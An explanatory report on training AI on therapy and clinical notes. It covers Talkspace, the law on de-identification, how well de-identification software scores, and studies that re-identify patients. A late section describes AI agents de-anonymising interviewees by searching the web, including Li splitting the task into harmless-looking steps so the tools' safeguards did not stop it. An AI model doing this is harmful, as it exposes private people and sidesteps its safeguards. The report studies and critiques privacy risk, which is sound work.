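How much clinical meaning survived is less certain. On another ten cases, the psychiatrists' own diagnoses matched the textbook's about equally well for Anonpsy's versions (a score of 0.719, where 1 is a perfect match) and the originals (0.725). They judged the textbook diagnosis consistent with 90% of the Anonpsy narratives and 96% of the originals. Ten cases are too few to rule out a real loss of meaning.

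GPT-5 scored 0.665 when diagnosing the 90 original cases, 0.618 on versions with only the identifiers masked, and 0.567 on Anonpsy's versions. Lim and Kim found no statistically significant difference between Anonpsy's versions and the originals, but the drop of about 15%, if real, would matter to anyone using the text to train a diagnostic tool.

The rewriting also replaces the patient's real job, sex, ethnicity and circumstances with invented ones, so nobody could use these records to study whether unemployment precedes relapse, or whether psychiatrists diagnose psychosis more readily in one ethnic group. Textbook cases are also tidier than real notes, and they come with the diagnosis. Lim and Kim left out two cases that involved more than one patient, including one of couples therapy, because the system assumes one patient per record. They caution against treating the rewritten text as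 risk-free.

### Talkspace's model

The largest known commercial use of therapy records for AI comes from Talkspace, a US company that offers therapy by text, audio and video. Its chief executive, Jon Cohen, has told investors that it holds 140 million messages containing 8 billion words, according to Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*. In August 2025, Cohen left open the possibility of licensing the company's planned language models to other organisations, according to Behavioral Health Business' *Talkspace Has Big Plans for Its LLMs*. If Talkspace licensed them, anything the models had memorised would reach people with no connection to the company.

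In June 2026 Talkspace launched Tee, a chatbot for adults that it describes as a mental health guide. Cohen told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Tee is not a clinician and does not provide therapy. Tee passes conversations that suggest a serious risk, such as suicide, to a human clinician. Talkspace built it on about 450 million pieces of data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes. The company says the data were anonymised and that users had consented to share them.

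Proof News reported that users give that consent by accepting a privacy policy that allows Talkspace to use their chat, audio and video to "develop new products". Users in the European Union can opt out of some processing, while those in the United States have no similar option but can ask the company to delete their data. The policy advises anyone uncomfortable with this not to use the service.

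That arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the rules for psychotherapy notes, which require a separate signed form and generally bar a clinic from refusing treatment to someone who does not sign. If message logs are ordinary PHI, as seems likely, HIPAA does not require consent to de-identify them. Talkspace's position then depends on how well it removed the identifiers, and some legal observers have questioned whether tools like Tee remove them well enough. In the published interviews, Cohen does not say how many identifiers the process missed or report results from an attack on the model.

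Tori Noble, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Proof News that anonymised information is easy to re-identify. That is too sweeping, but it is more plausible for long conversations about a person's life than for a table of diagnoses. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, contrasted clicking on a policy with the care therapists take in getting informed consent.

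In 2022 Talkspace's chief legal officer told US senators that data related to users' treatment were "strictly used for therapeutic purposes". But the company now uses such data for a product that it says is not therapy. Talkspace could reply that the assurance was about identifiable data.

Linda Michaels, a psychologist who co-founded the Psychotherapy Action Network, objects to the transcripts existing at all, since therapists traditionally write only a few sentences about a session. The company once sued her and her organisation for libel over a letter criticising it, but a court dismissed the case on jurisdictional grounds.

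In a lawsuit that Proof News uncovered, a nurse practitioner sued AdventHealth, a US healthcare provider, for pregnancy discrimination. She had lost her job there in 2021, when she was nearly nine months pregnant, and then began therapy through Talkspace, which AdventHealth offered as a staff benefit. After her therapist agreed to testify for her, AdventHealth's lawyers obtained a court order for her Talkspace records, including a transcript of every word she had typed to the therapist. The judge eventually ruled for AdventHealth.

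A court ordered Talkspace to hand over stored messages, and no AI model revealed anything. The same disclosure could have happened if the company had never trained a model. AI is indirectly relevant because a company that wants to train models on therapy has a reason to keep complete logs, and a court can order it to produce whatever it keeps.

### The case for training on therapy data

The strongest reason to use this data is that many people who need a therapist cannot get one. Mandal and colleagues say a shortage of trained therapists leaves many patients undiagnosed, and that models could help clinicians recognise illness sooner. In WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated*, the Harvard bioethicist I. Glenn Cohen points to long waiting lists and high costs, and argues that automation could help if society will not or cannot train enough therapists.

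Many people already take their problems to chatbots. The Chamber's article cites a survey by the American Psychological Association in which nearly two in five psychologists had patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves. Without a model trained on real therapy, these patients may use a general chatbot whose developers had no access to therapy sessions. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist who chairs the association's committee on mental health technology, told WHYY that the available datasets do not contain full therapy sessions and that people without clinical training build many of the bots. Good examples of real therapy could teach a model how a clinician responds to a delusion or a hint that a patient is suicidal.

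Keeping the data out of research also has drawbacks. According to Mandal and colleagues, many patients refuse to be recorded because they doubt that anyone can protect the recordings. The resulting datasets are small, so the models are biased and hard to test. Better privacy protection could therefore lead to better tools. Ford and colleagues argue that if researchers may use only coded data, psychiatry will fall further behind specialties that record more in codes. Patients consulted about research on clinical text have generally supported it, with conditions, and one called its current neglect an "atrocious waste".

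There is some evidence that these data are useful. The South London register has supported more than 300 published studies and over 100 programs that extract information from notes. Talkspace reported that the accuracy of its suicide-risk detector rose from 83% to 92% after it was retrained on recent messages. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, because if 2% of messages showed a risk, a program that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate. Still, the way people talk about suicide changes, so a detector trained on old messages may miss someone who needs help. A small privacy risk could be well worth taking to prevent that.

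Some of these benefits require more exposure of patients' words than others. The South London programs mostly turn notes into tables for statistical analysis, inside a facility that controls who sees the text. A chatbot has to learn from conversations and then produce text for strangers, so it could reveal anything it memorised. Developers can replace some of the real conversations with synthetic ones. Mandal and colleagues cite a study in which interviews written by ChatGPT improved the diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder, but only when combined with real data, so synthetic text may reduce the need for patients' words without eliminating it.

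Developers could ask for proper consent to use the real conversations that remain. In a counterexample reported by WHYY, an anonymous website paid people $50 for 45 minutes of clear audio from their therapy sessions, and clients recorded their therapists without telling them. Jackson contrasts this with the recordings she learned from as a student, which clients had agreed to on specific terms and only trainee therapists could hear. A company could meet a similar standard by using separate consent forms for the client and the therapist. Ford and colleagues cite a study that found broad support for a databank of clinical text donated by patients.

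Developers could not easily get consent from the people clients talk about, because asking Neil would reveal that Marsh had talked about him. They could only disguise Neil as thoroughly as the patient, then check whether he or his wife would still recognise him.

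## De-identification and how its success is measured

Hospitals that share notes for training usually assure patients that software has removed the identifying details first. That assurance may be based on a legal standard or a test score, but neither guarantees that nobody can recognise the patient.

### De-identified, pseudonymised, anonymous

US law uses the term de-identification for the removal or replacement of listed identifiers. EU and UK law refer instead to pseudonymisation and anonymous data. Pseudonymisation replaces the details that point to a person with a code or other substitute, while someone keeps the information needed to reverse the swap. Data are anonymous only if no one can identify the people in them by means reasonably likely to be used. Ford and colleagues equate de-identified text with pseudonymised text, which EU and UK law still treat as personal data. Anonymous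 data fall outside data protection law.

Suppose Harbour General labels Ellen Marsh's summary "4471", deletes everything on the US list of identifiers, and keeps a locked table showing that 4471 is Marsh. If the hospital is in Ohio, HIPAA allows it to keep the table, as long as the code is not derived from information about her and the hospital does not reveal how to reverse it. The Privacy Rule then no longer covers the summary. If the hospital is in Ireland, the same summary is still Marsh's personal data when the hospital holds it, because the hospital can look up who she is.

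The law is less clear for a company that receives the summary without the table. *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the EU, summarises its ruling on a similar transfer, in which an EU agency sent the consultancy Deloitte coded comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. The court held that coded data are not personal data for everyone in every case, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But it also held that the agency's duty to tell people about the transfer depended on whether the agency itself could identify them. By the same reasoning, the Irish hospital would have to tell patients about the company even if the company could never identify them.

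The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts notes in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that the GDPR defines personal data identically. The definition looks likely to last. In October 2026 the member states agreed a position for negotiations on simplifying these rules, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position is not yet law, but according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, it keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation.

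### HIPAA's two methods

HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains the two ways US hospitals can de-identify data. One of them, Safe Harbor, requires them to remove 18 categories of identifiers of the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members.

| Type | Safe Harbor categories |
|---|---|
| Person | Names; full-face photographs; biometric identifiers such as voiceprints |
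| Place | Anything smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover |
| Time | Every part of a date except the year, and ages over 89 |
| Contact details | Telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses |
| Personal numbers | Social Security; medical record; health plan; account; certificate or licence |
| Equipment and internet | Vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses |
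| Anything else | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code |

After this treatment, Marsh's summary might read:

> [Name], 61, came to Harbour General in 2026 with pneumonia and went home in 2026. She drives the school bus in [place] and lives with her brother, a former patient on this ward. She has had HIV since 2009, and her brother does not know. She will finish her antibiotics at home. Dr Osei will see her in clinic in 2026.

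Dr Osei's name can stay because HHS does not require hospitals to remove the names of their staff. The mentions of the bus and the brother can stay unless the hospital has "actual knowledge", which HHS defines as clear and direct knowledge, that the remaining information could identify the patient. In HHS's examples, a hospital fails this test if it leaves in the occupation "former president of the State University", or a multiple birth that it knows the press has covered. It does not fail merely because it has read studies of re-identification, and it does not have to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills.

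HHS acknowledges that a narrative about a patient's history or lifestyle may readily allow identification, but it leaves such details to the actual knowledge test. This test works poorly at scale because a hospital that runs software over a million notes has read almost none of them, so it will rarely have clear and direct knowledge that a note contains an identifying story.

The second method, Expert Determination, could take into account the story a note tells. Someone with suitable statistical or scientific experience must determine and document that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small". HHS sets no number for "very small" and requires no particular qualification. The expert considers how distinctive the details are, whether they stay the same over time, and whether they also appear in a source that names people. HHS cites estimates that the combination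 of year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, while the combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half.

An expert's finding applies to particular recipients in a particular setting, and some experts give it an expiry date. A finding about notes in a locked research facility would not cover a public chatbot trained on the same notes. HHS warns that under either method the remaining risk is very small but "not zero".

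### How software finds and replaces identifiers

The earliest programs used rules, such as lists of names and patterns for telephone numbers. Ford and colleagues describe one, developed on intensive-care nursing notes, with a best recall of 0.97 and a best precision of 0.75. When other researchers applied it to another language, recall reached at most 0.76 and precision at most 0.23. Rules also handle ambiguous text poorly, such as HHS's example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio. They work much better when the program looks up the patient's name in the hospital's own system, as in South London. An Australian program of this kind removed every patient name in its test.

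Later programs learned from notes in which people had marked the identifiers, and judged each word partly by its context. Systems built around the 2014 de-identification contest reached recall and precision of 0.97 to 0.99. Because researchers outside the clinical team usually aren't allowed to see real identifiers, much English-language development has relied on one shared collection of marked-up notes. Scores tend to fall on notes from other hospitals.

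A general language model can de-identify notes with only written instructions. It rewrites the whole note with the identifiers replaced, which is slow and can also change words that should have been left alone. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) compared two large models with BERT, a much smaller model trained on 1,000 discharge summaries to label identifiers. On similar summaries, BERT had a recall of 0.99 and processed about 2,000 words a second. The large models had a recall of 0.97, removed far more text by mistake, and processed about ten words a second.

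De-identification software replaces the identifiers it finds with either markers, such as "[NAME]", or invented surrogates. Markers make any name the software missed stand out. Surrogates help hide missed names, an approach called "hiding in plain sight". If the software changes "Ellen Marsh" to "Joan Pell" but misses "Colin", the reader cannot tell which name is real. Ford and colleagues cite two studies in which readers found it nearly impossible to spot the real identifiers, even when clinicians read their own notes.

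From this they estimate the risk of re-identification by multiplying three probabilities: that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it as real, and that the attacker gets access to the notes. With good software and a secure facility, the estimated risk is close to zero. But because the estimate only covers missed identifiers, it leaves out the risk that a reader recognises Marsh from the bus and the brother, details the software was never meant to remove.

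### One hundred cancer notes in Houston

Palacios and colleagues' test on children's cancer notes shows how much a de-identification score depends on the notes and on the people who mark them. They drew 100 notes at random from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. Three trained annotators marked 5,322 identifiers in 97 of the notes and found none in the other three. Dates made up 72.1% of the identifiers and names 22.3%.

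The researchers ran eight language models on the notes, along with two purpose-built systems (Stanford's TiDE and OpenMed PII) and two simpler programs. The table shows results for the first set of instructions, which listed HIPAA's 18 categories with examples. TiDE's precision is calculated from its published recall and F1.

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 0.57 | 0.96 |
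| Text patterns and a general name-finder | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Stanford TiDE | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| OpenMed PII | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

The general name-finder's precision was low because it labelled drugs, diagnoses and body parts as names. Two of the eight language models malfunctioned, one by cutting its output short and the other by removing text erratically. The other six had recall at least 0.15 higher than TiDE's.

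That comparison is somewhat unfair to TiDE, which normally checks each note against a list of the patient's real details. The researchers switched this feature off so that every system had the same input. On 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, TiDE's recall was about 0.97 with or without the list, and the language models' lead was small. The models' big advantage was on identifiers that require context to recognize, such as pager codes and internal telephone extensions, which are common in the cancer notes.

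Even the best models missed identifiers that only local staff would recognise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 identifiers in its main run, and 61 of them were specific to the institution, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the building name Mark Wallace Tower. Adding instructions that named four kinds of local identifier recovered 48 of the 61 and raised average recall from 0.958 to 0.975, but precision fell from 0.881 to 0.807 because the model also removed more clinical content. A third version of the instructions listed things to keep, such as laboratory values and drug doses, which raised precision to 0.829 and lowered recall to 0.969. None of 14 more elaborate arrangements, such as having a second model check the first, had a better F1 than a single pass with the third version.

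The researchers wrote the extra instructions after studying errors on these same 100 notes, so the improvement is probably larger than a hospital would see on new notes. Another hospital would also need its own list, and might disagree about what belongs on it. Palacios and colleagues count a hospital's abbreviation as an identifier under Safe Harbor's final category, but Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Morpheus*, an evaluation of a Greek system, that Safe Harbor does not require removing the hospital's name.

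The researchers also found that their answer key was incomplete. The models had removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted these as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them, covering 22 local terms, and judged every one a true identifier. The researchers then marked those terms wherever they appeared in the ten notes with the largest disagreements, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. With the first instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall on these notes fell from 0.972 under the old key to 0.847 under the new one, entirely because of the added identifiers.

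The drop would be smaller across all 100 notes, because the researchers chose the ten where the models and the annotators disagreed most. But the new key is probably still incomplete, because the expert looked only at terms that a model had flagged. An identifier that both the models and the annotators missed is not counted as an error. Any hospital that measures recall against human marking has this problem, which makes the software look better than it is.

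### What a recall of 0.975 leaves behind

The 97 notes contained about 55 identifiers each. At a recall of 0.975, the software misses 2.5% of them, or about 1.4 per note. If the misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 55 in a note is 0.975^55, or about 25%, so about three notes in four would keep at least one identifier. To remove every identifier from 95% of such notes, the software would need a recall above 0.999.

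The true share of Houston notes that kept an identifier was probably somewhat below three in four, because some notes were much shorter and had fewer identifiers to miss. Misses may also cluster, which would leave more identifiers in fewer notes. Even so, assuming that misses are independent can give accurate predictions. Rorris and colleagues tested their system on 500 synthetic Greek discharge notes with about 16 identifiers each, and it removed 96.59% of the identifiers. The same calculation predicts that 42% of notes would keep at least one, and 42.0% did.

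Whether a note is fully de-identified depends as much on how many identifiers it contains as on the software. Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, tested three models on short triage notes from the emergency department in Bordeaux. Fewer than a third of the notes contained any identifier, and those that did averaged two. The best model, Mistral 7B, removed every identifier from 93% of the notes that contained any.

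Most surviving identifiers, however, cannot identify anyone on their own. Nearly three-quarters of the identifiers in Houston were dates. If "9 March" survives in Marsh's summary, it shows only that something happened to a patient on a day when the hospital treated hundreds of people. Ford and colleagues point out that a stray "James" reveals similarly little in the UK. Of the 271 identifiers that survived in the Greek notes, 199 concerned the hospital, mostly its letterhead, 55 were partial dates and 14 were fragments of a home address. Only three were complete details linked to a patient (two relatives' telephone numbers and one companion's surname), so 0.6% of notes had a serious leak, not 42%.

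In Bordeaux, four of the 3,000 notes still contained a name, and only one of those names was a patient's. At that rate, a million notes would contain about 330 patients' names, but one case is too few to estimate the rate with any confidence. The Bordeaux team calls its method pseudonymisation because a rare disease or a very specific description could in theory still identify a patient.

On the Houston notes, a program that found every name but missed 3.5% of the dates would score 0.975. A program that found every date but missed 11% of the names would get the same overall score, but it would leave 133 names in 97 notes, and only that result would be alarming. Palacios and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recall separately for each category. A hospital should also ask how many notes still contain a patient's name, because patients would want to know that.

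### Missing scores and altered facts

Published scores are also hard to compare. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, reviewed studies that used language models for de-identification and found little agreement on test data or on what to report. Two studies tested GPT-4 without giving it examples, on notes from the same contest collection, and reported F1 scores of 0.58 and 0.99. Some studies omitted their final instructions to the model, so nobody could repeat the test. Others gave only accuracy, which is misleading because most words in a note are not identifiers. In one study, GPT-4 had 99% accuracy but missed 17% of the identifiers.

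The review also examined what software removes by mistake. The researchers ran several systems on 204 Canadian letters referring patients to a rheumatologist and on 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC, the public hospital collection. They sampled 500 wrongful removals from each system they studied closely, and a computer scientist and a physician judged whether each one changed clinical information. Physicians then rated how serious the changes were.

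In the discharge summaries, 252 of the 500 sampled removals by the language model Llama 3.3 changed clinical information, and physicians rated 195 of those changes as serious. Deidentify, an older program, did worse, with 444 changes, 387 of them serious. In the referral letters, Llama 3.3 probably did less damage overall than an adapted version of Deidentify, although its sample contained the most changes of any system, 89 compared with 22 for the adapted Deidentify. Llama 3.3 wrongly removed about 2,400 tokens in total, and the adapted Deidentify about 18,500. Multiplying these totals by the sampled rates gives about 430 clinically important removals for Llama 3.3 and 810 for the adapted Deidentify.

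Surrogates make it harder to notice when de-identification has altered clinical terms by mistake. Rorris and colleagues checked 6,747 clinical items in their Greek notes and found that the system had altered 2.8% of them. Three-quarters of the altered items were drug names or terms containing a person's surname, such as the names of some diseases and operations. The system replaced them with invented names, so "Parkinson's disease" might become "Pell's disease". A gap would show that something was missing, but a model trained on the altered note could learn a disease that does not exist.

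Automatic checks do not reliably catch this. One existing method uses a program to assign diagnosis codes to the note before and after de-identification, then compares the two sets of codes. It misses changes that leave the diagnosis intact, such as a deleted test result or family history. Aghakasiri and colleagues found that its scores were barely related to the physicians' judgements. Their own method uses a language model to judge whether each passage has lost clinical meaning. Its results agreed better with the physicians' judgements, but only weakly on Llama 3.3's versions of the discharge summaries.

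### Unequal protection

An average score can also hide poor protection for some patients. Zambare and colleagues trained models on notes with typical US names, addresses and telephone numbers, then replaced those details with ones typical of other languages, written in the Latin alphabet. BERT's recall fell from 0.99 to between 0.75 and 0.83 for identifiers based on Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French and Bengali. Llama 3.3 had a recall of at least 0.95 for every language, but it removed too much other text.

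If de-identification software had a recall of 0.75 for 5% of a hospital's patients and 0.99 for everyone else, its average recall would be 0.978, slightly better than the best average recall for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Houston. But in notes with 55 identifiers each, the software would miss about 14 identifiers per note for the first group and about one every two notes for the rest. The first group's names may also be rarer locally, which would make each missed name easier to trace.

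The real gap is probably smaller, because the researchers changed every identifier in a note. A patient in Chicago with a Bengali name still has a Chicago address and telephone number, which US-trained software should recognise. The invented details also came from a software library with a limited range of names for some languages.

A simple remedy is to train the model on identifiers from several languages and regional varieties of English. When the researchers did this with BERT, its recall was at least 0.98 for each of the five languages, even when they left that language out of the training. They found little difference between men's and women's names, although they cite earlier research that found differences by both gender and race.

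The Houston study did not compare groups of patients, because the researchers never extracted the details that would define those groups, and some of those details are identifiers. A hospital could avoid this problem as Zambare and colleagues did, by putting invented names typical of its patients into notes whose real names it has already removed. It could then count how many of the invented names the software misses for each group.

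## Re-identifying patients from de-identified notes

Even perfect de-identification software leaves most of a note in place. Someone trying to identify the patient can compare the remaining text with other sources, such as a voter list, a newspaper or a neighbour's memory. Privacy researchers call this linkage, and it works when the details shared by the note and another source fit only one person.

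The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney describes a 1997 case in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*. Massachusetts planned to share medical data on its employees without names or addresses, but with each person's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. An average ZIP code has only about 25,000 residents, and birth date and sex can combine in about 57,000 ways, so most people should be the only one in their ZIP code with their combination. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where the state's governor lived, for $20. Only one voter matched the governor's birth date, sex and ZIP code, and only one person in the medical data did, so that record was his. The experiment influenced HIPAA, whose Safe Harbor method removes full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes.

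### Newspaper stories and hospital records

Sweeney later tested a file of 648,384 hospital stays from 2011, which Washington State sold to anyone for $50. It had no names, but it gave each patient's sex, ZIP code, age in months, hospital, month of discharge and diagnosis codes.

Sweeney searched a newspaper archive for stories from the same year about people who had gone to hospital, mostly after road accidents and assaults. The stories identified 81 people whose records should have been in the file. A typical story gave a man's name, age and town, the day he crashed his motorcycle and the hospital he went to. An online public-records service supplied his date of birth and ZIP code. A program then searched the file for a man of that age and ZIP code who had been at that hospital in the right period and whose record had a code for a vehicle accident.

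Thirty-five of the 81 people (43%) matched exactly one record, ten matched two, 11 matched three or more, and 25 matched none. A reporter tried to phone 14 of the 35 and reached eight, who all confirmed that the record was theirs. Eight is a small sample, and a method that was right only 70% of the time would still get all eight right about 6% of the time. Ten of the 35 records contained sensitive information, such as venereal disease or drug dependency, although most of those ten people were in hospital because of a vehicle accident.

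Patients could also be re-identified without the program. Sweeney hired a temporary worker with no technical or medical training to work on five cases that the program had failed to match exactly. The worker solved all five in two working days by searching the internet for details that the first news story had left out or got wrong. Washington State responded by restricting the detailed file to applicants who pass a review.

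The Washington file was more detailed than Safe Harbor allows, so the result doesn't show how well Safe Harbor works. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues repeated the experiment in Maine and Vermont, then reduced the data to approximate Safe Harbor. Matches fell from 69 of 244 people (28.3%) to eight (3.2%) in Maine, and from 16 of 47 (34%) to five (10.6%) in Vermont. The researchers did not check any of these matches with patients. Their reduced Maine file kept the names of seven larger towns, which Safe Harbor would remove, so the 3.2% may be slightly high.

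*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) gives a much lower figure. The review covers 14 published attacks, six of them on health data. Only one of the six used data that met Safe Harbor, and it correctly identified two of 15,000 patients, or 0.013%. Sweeney objects that this attack merely repeated her 1997 method on data that had since been redacted to defeat it. El Emam and colleagues call the evidence insufficient to judge de-identification. In a 2015 *Correction*, they added that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a company that anonymises health data. In their full statement of interests, they all also declare that they consult on de-identification for governments and companies.

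The rates differ so much partly because the attackers knew different things. The attack on 15,000 patients compared hospital admissions with a marketing database, which would rarely show why someone had been in hospital. A news story gives the reason, place and date of a hospital stay, which is roughly what Ellen Marsh's neighbours know about her pneumonia.

### The argument that useful notes stay linked to patients

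These studies all used coded records. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that clinical notes have a deeper problem, which no list of identifiers to remove can fix. The researchers work at New York University, whose hospital system also trained Lang1.

The paper's argument starts from the premise that a person's identity, including their sex, address and occupation, influences which illnesses they get and what else they tell a doctor. In the paper's invented example, a patient is pregnant and loves dressage. The second premise is that de-identification removes only listed details, so it deletes the patient's date of birth and ZIP code but leaves the pregnancy and the dressage. The third is that the medical content has to stay, because without it nobody would want the note.

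A reader can therefore use what remains to infer what the software deleted. The pregnancy shows that the patient is a woman of childbearing age, and dressage suggests that she lives in a wealthy area. Jiang and colleagues call this a paradox because the content that makes the note useful also ties it to the patient.

The premises are hard to dispute, but a link to identity can be very weak. Diabetes is more common in some neighbourhoods than in others, yet learning that a patient has diabetes barely narrows down who they are. The argument shows that some risk remains, but not whether it is large enough to matter. HHS never promised zero risk. The third premise applies only to the medical content. A developer could delete the mention of dressage without harming a model that predicts complications of pregnancy, although deleting such details from a psychiatric note would do more damage.

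### The New York test

To measure the link, Jiang and colleagues collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone and removed identifiers with Philter, a mainly rule-based program. They trained versions of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, on notes from 80% of the patients and tested them on notes from another 10%, about 17,000 people. Each version was trained to predict one of six attributes from a de-identified note: the patient's sex, the patient's borough, the year of the note, the month of the note, whether the patient's area was richer or poorer than the median, and whether the patient's insurance was public or private.

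The models predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time and the month only slightly better than chance. For borough, the researchers also varied how much of the note the model could read. The AUC (the same measure as AUROC, but in per cent, so 50 is chance) was 58.57 with the diagnosis alone, 78.35 with the scrubbed note and 82.78 with the full note.

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the small gap between the last two figures that the vast majority of the re-identification risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share. That does not follow, because predicting a borough is different from identifying a person. The name "Ellen Marsh" in a full note identifies the patient but is little help in guessing her borough. Some of the signal in the scrubbed notes may also come from street or clinic names that Philter missed, which better software would remove. The diagnosis-only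 result avoids this problem and is the best evidence for the paradox, but it shows only a weak link.

### From a borough to a person

The researchers then used the six predictions to look for each patient in a database. The attacker keeps everyone who matches the predictions and picks one of them at random. The probability of re-identification is therefore the chance that the patient is in the matching group, multiplied by one over the size of the group:

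P(re-identification) = P(right group) × 1 / (group size)

If the attacker finds the right group half the time and the group has 150 people, the probability is 0.5 × 1/150, or about 0.33%. The other rows of this table, also with invented figures, show what happens when the attacker guesses more broadly, has a longer list of people, or knows the patient's age.

| Attack | Chance of the right group | People in the group | Chance of picking the patient |
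|---|---|---|---|
| Match on one predicted borough | 50% | 150 | 0.33% |
| Match on the two likeliest boroughs | 75% | 300 | 0.25% |
| One borough, with a list ten times as long | 50% | 1,500 | 0.03% |
| One borough, plus the patient's exact age | 50% | 3 | 17% |

A broader guess is more likely to include the patient but also matches more people. Jiang and colleagues tried every combination of broad and narrow guesses, and the best gave a 0.34% probability of re-identification. Always guessing the most common value of each attribute gave at best 0.0091%, about 37 times lower. Among the 17,000 test patients, that is about 58 people re-identified, compared with one or two for the baseline.

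### Which way the 0.34% is wrong

Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker's database covers every patient, but acknowledge that a real one might not. By their formula, gaps that occur at random would not change the attacker's chance of identifying a patient. If half the patients are missing, the right person is half as likely to be on the list, but the groups are also half as large.

The more generous assumption is that the attacker's list contains only the test patients. A blind guess among 17,000 people would be right 0.006% of the time, which is close to the reported baseline, so the list apparently held no one else. It also had to include the year and month of each note. A billing clerk or a thief with the hospital's appointment file might have such a list. A stranger with a voter list would have no visit dates and would also have to search through city residents who had never been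 patients, so 0.34% is far too high an estimate of that stranger's success rate.

Other choices make the figure too low. The six attributes don't include age, although Safe Harbor allows notes to give ages up to 89. If the database also gave ages, a group of 150 might shrink to about three people, as in the last row of the table. The random pick is unrealistic because a real attacker would reread the note and look for the person in the group who drives a school bus.

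The attacker's model, BERT, was also weak by current standards. It has 110 million weights, and the researchers used it only to fill in six categories. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, used models of similar size but trained them to match whole notes to whole patient profiles. One model turned each scrubbed note into a list of numbers, another did the same for each profile, and training brought the lists for the same patient closer together. For each new note, the attack then chose the profile whose list was closest to the note's.

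Morris and colleagues tested this on notes about heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine, another New York centre. Even after software had masked more than 20% of the text, the attack matched over 9% of the notes to the right patient out of several thousand. In one case a patient's age, sex and city were enough to identify them, because nobody else in the database shared all three.

That result probably exaggerates the risk from ordinary notes. The researchers selected notes that contained many of the details in the profiles, and the attacker could learn from tens of thousands of other notes whose patients were known. But it shows that a small model can do much better than 0.34% when it can use the whole profile.

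### Attackers that can search the web

Until recently, an attacker without a patient list needed a lot of time. Branson, Good and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, hired independent investigators to try to identify the 500 US patients in an anonymised report on an eye drop trial. Using social media, death records and other public sources, the investigators found six suspected matches, all with low confidence, after about 24 hours of work on each. The test's sponsors had an interest in the outcome, since Branson worked for the drug's manufacturer and Privacy Analytics had anonymised the report. Still, the test is evidence that careful anonymisation can protect patients even when the text is public.

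AI agents that search the web could do much of the work of re-identification. The best evidence so far comes from 1,250 de-identified interviews that Anthropic published, in which professionals discussed their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary AI tools to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work. The attack needed only a few plain-language requests. The tools' safeguards did not prevent it, because Li could split the task into steps that each looked harmless.

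In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built a test with known answers. They took 822 real people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages, and had a language model write an invented interview for each. They then removed names and other direct identifiers and told AI agents to identify the speakers. The five best agents succeeded on 47% to 48% of the transcripts. Some models identified 15% to 28% of the speakers without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

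For the six strongest agents with web search, 18% to 45% of the names each agent proposed were correct, rising to 89% to 97% when the agent expressed high confidence. Accuracy on the high-confidence names matters more for privacy than the average success rate, because an attacker can discard the doubtful answers and act on the rest.

Most patients are harder to find than these 822 people, all of whom had web pages about them. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify matches for only 43 (3.4%). A discharge note about a retired man with pneumonia may match nothing online. The risk is greatest for patients whose illness or accident made the news, like those in Washington State, and for people with a public profile.

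### Why the risk does not scale to 278 million people

Jiang and colleagues apply their 0.34% risk to the 278 million people living in US cities and conclude that accepting it would expose more than 800,000 of them. This contradicts their own formula. If the population doubles and the attacker still has the same six attributes, every group also doubles in size, so the chance of picking the right person halves and the expected number of people identified stays at about 58.

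The six attributes have 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 possible combinations. An attacker who predicted all six perfectly and then picked at random among the people who matched would identify, on average, one person per combination, so at most 5,760 people, however large the country.

An attacker could reach a much higher total by repeating the attack in about 16,000 places, each with 17,000 patients, a complete patient list and a model trained on local notes. A more realistic attack would add details such as age or a rare diagnosis, which make the groups smaller. So 800,000 is not a sound estimate, but the formula doesn't show that the true number is small.

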